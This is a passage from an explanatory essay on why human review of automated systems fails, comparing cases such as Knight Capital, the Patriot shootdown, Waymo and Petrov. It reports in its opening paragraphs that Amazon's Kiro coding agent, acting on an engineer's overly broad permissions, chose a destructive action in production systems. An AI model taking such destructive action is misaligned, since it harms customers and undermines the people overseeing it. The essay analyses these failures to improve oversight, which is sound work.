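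Amazon blamed human error instead of AI. It said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Human error and AI error are compatible explanations, since the permissions let the agent act and the agent chose a destructive action. Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to the production systems that customers use.

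This rule should do little harm compared with the damage it could prevent. If a review delays each change by ten minutes, 78 changes are delayed by a total of 13 hours. Preventing one 13-hour interruption in those 78 changes would make up for the delay, even if a minute of delay were as harmful as a minute of interruption, which it normally is not. But the second engineer has to see that the agent plans to delete something. A reviewer who approves an engineer's access without seeing the agent's commands could miss the same mistake.

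### The same causes in different cases

In most of these cases, the urgent decision was not the first chance to prevent the error.

| Case | Time for the urgent decision | Earlier chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | About one minute | Exercises in which the identification signals performed badly |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes of trading | The days after the faulty installation, and 89 minutes of warning emails |
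| Lavender | About 20 seconds, as reported | The time between marking a person and planning a strike |
| Minab | Unknown | The years after an analyst noticed changes at the site |
| Waymo | Minutes, while blocking traffic | Any time before the fleet outgrew its confirmation rules |
| Amazon's coding agent | Unknown | When the engineer received overly broad permissions |

Laboratory experiments on time pressure suggest that more time at the last moment would have helped some reviewers. The Patriot crew, for example, might have seen the Tornado change course. But another minute with an outdated database entry would not have revealed a school, and Knight's staff made the problem worse during their 45 minutes. Reviewers also need evidence that could contradict the machine, and in these cases only Petrov clearly had such evidence and used it.

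Organisations also failed to prepare a suitable holding action. Knight had no rule for disconnecting its system, and Waymo's cars stopped in places where stopping caused new problems. Someone has to choose the holding action before an emergency and test it, including by checking what happens if a hundred machines take it at once.

The workload can also grow without a matching change in review. Waymo kept a procedure from its early days as its fleet expanded, and Maven multiplied the number of targets while the military cut staff who worked on civilian harm. Knight had a version of this problem too. After losing nearly $7.5 million in 2011 because a trading desk mistakenly used test data, it fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

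These causes may be less specific to disasters than they look. Investigators start with a disaster and search backwards, so they find unread emails and missing checks. They do not examine the brokers who also ignored error messages that week and lost nothing. An organisation would need to compare bad days with ordinary ones to learn which weaknesses matter most.

Successful reviews rarely lead to an inquiry, and Petrov's decision became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Aviation partly addresses this problem through a NASA programme that has accepted confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers in the United States since 1976. Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot be used to calculate what share of mistakes is caught, but a similar system for AI would record some of the mistakes that reviewers stopped in time and the information that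 let them do so.
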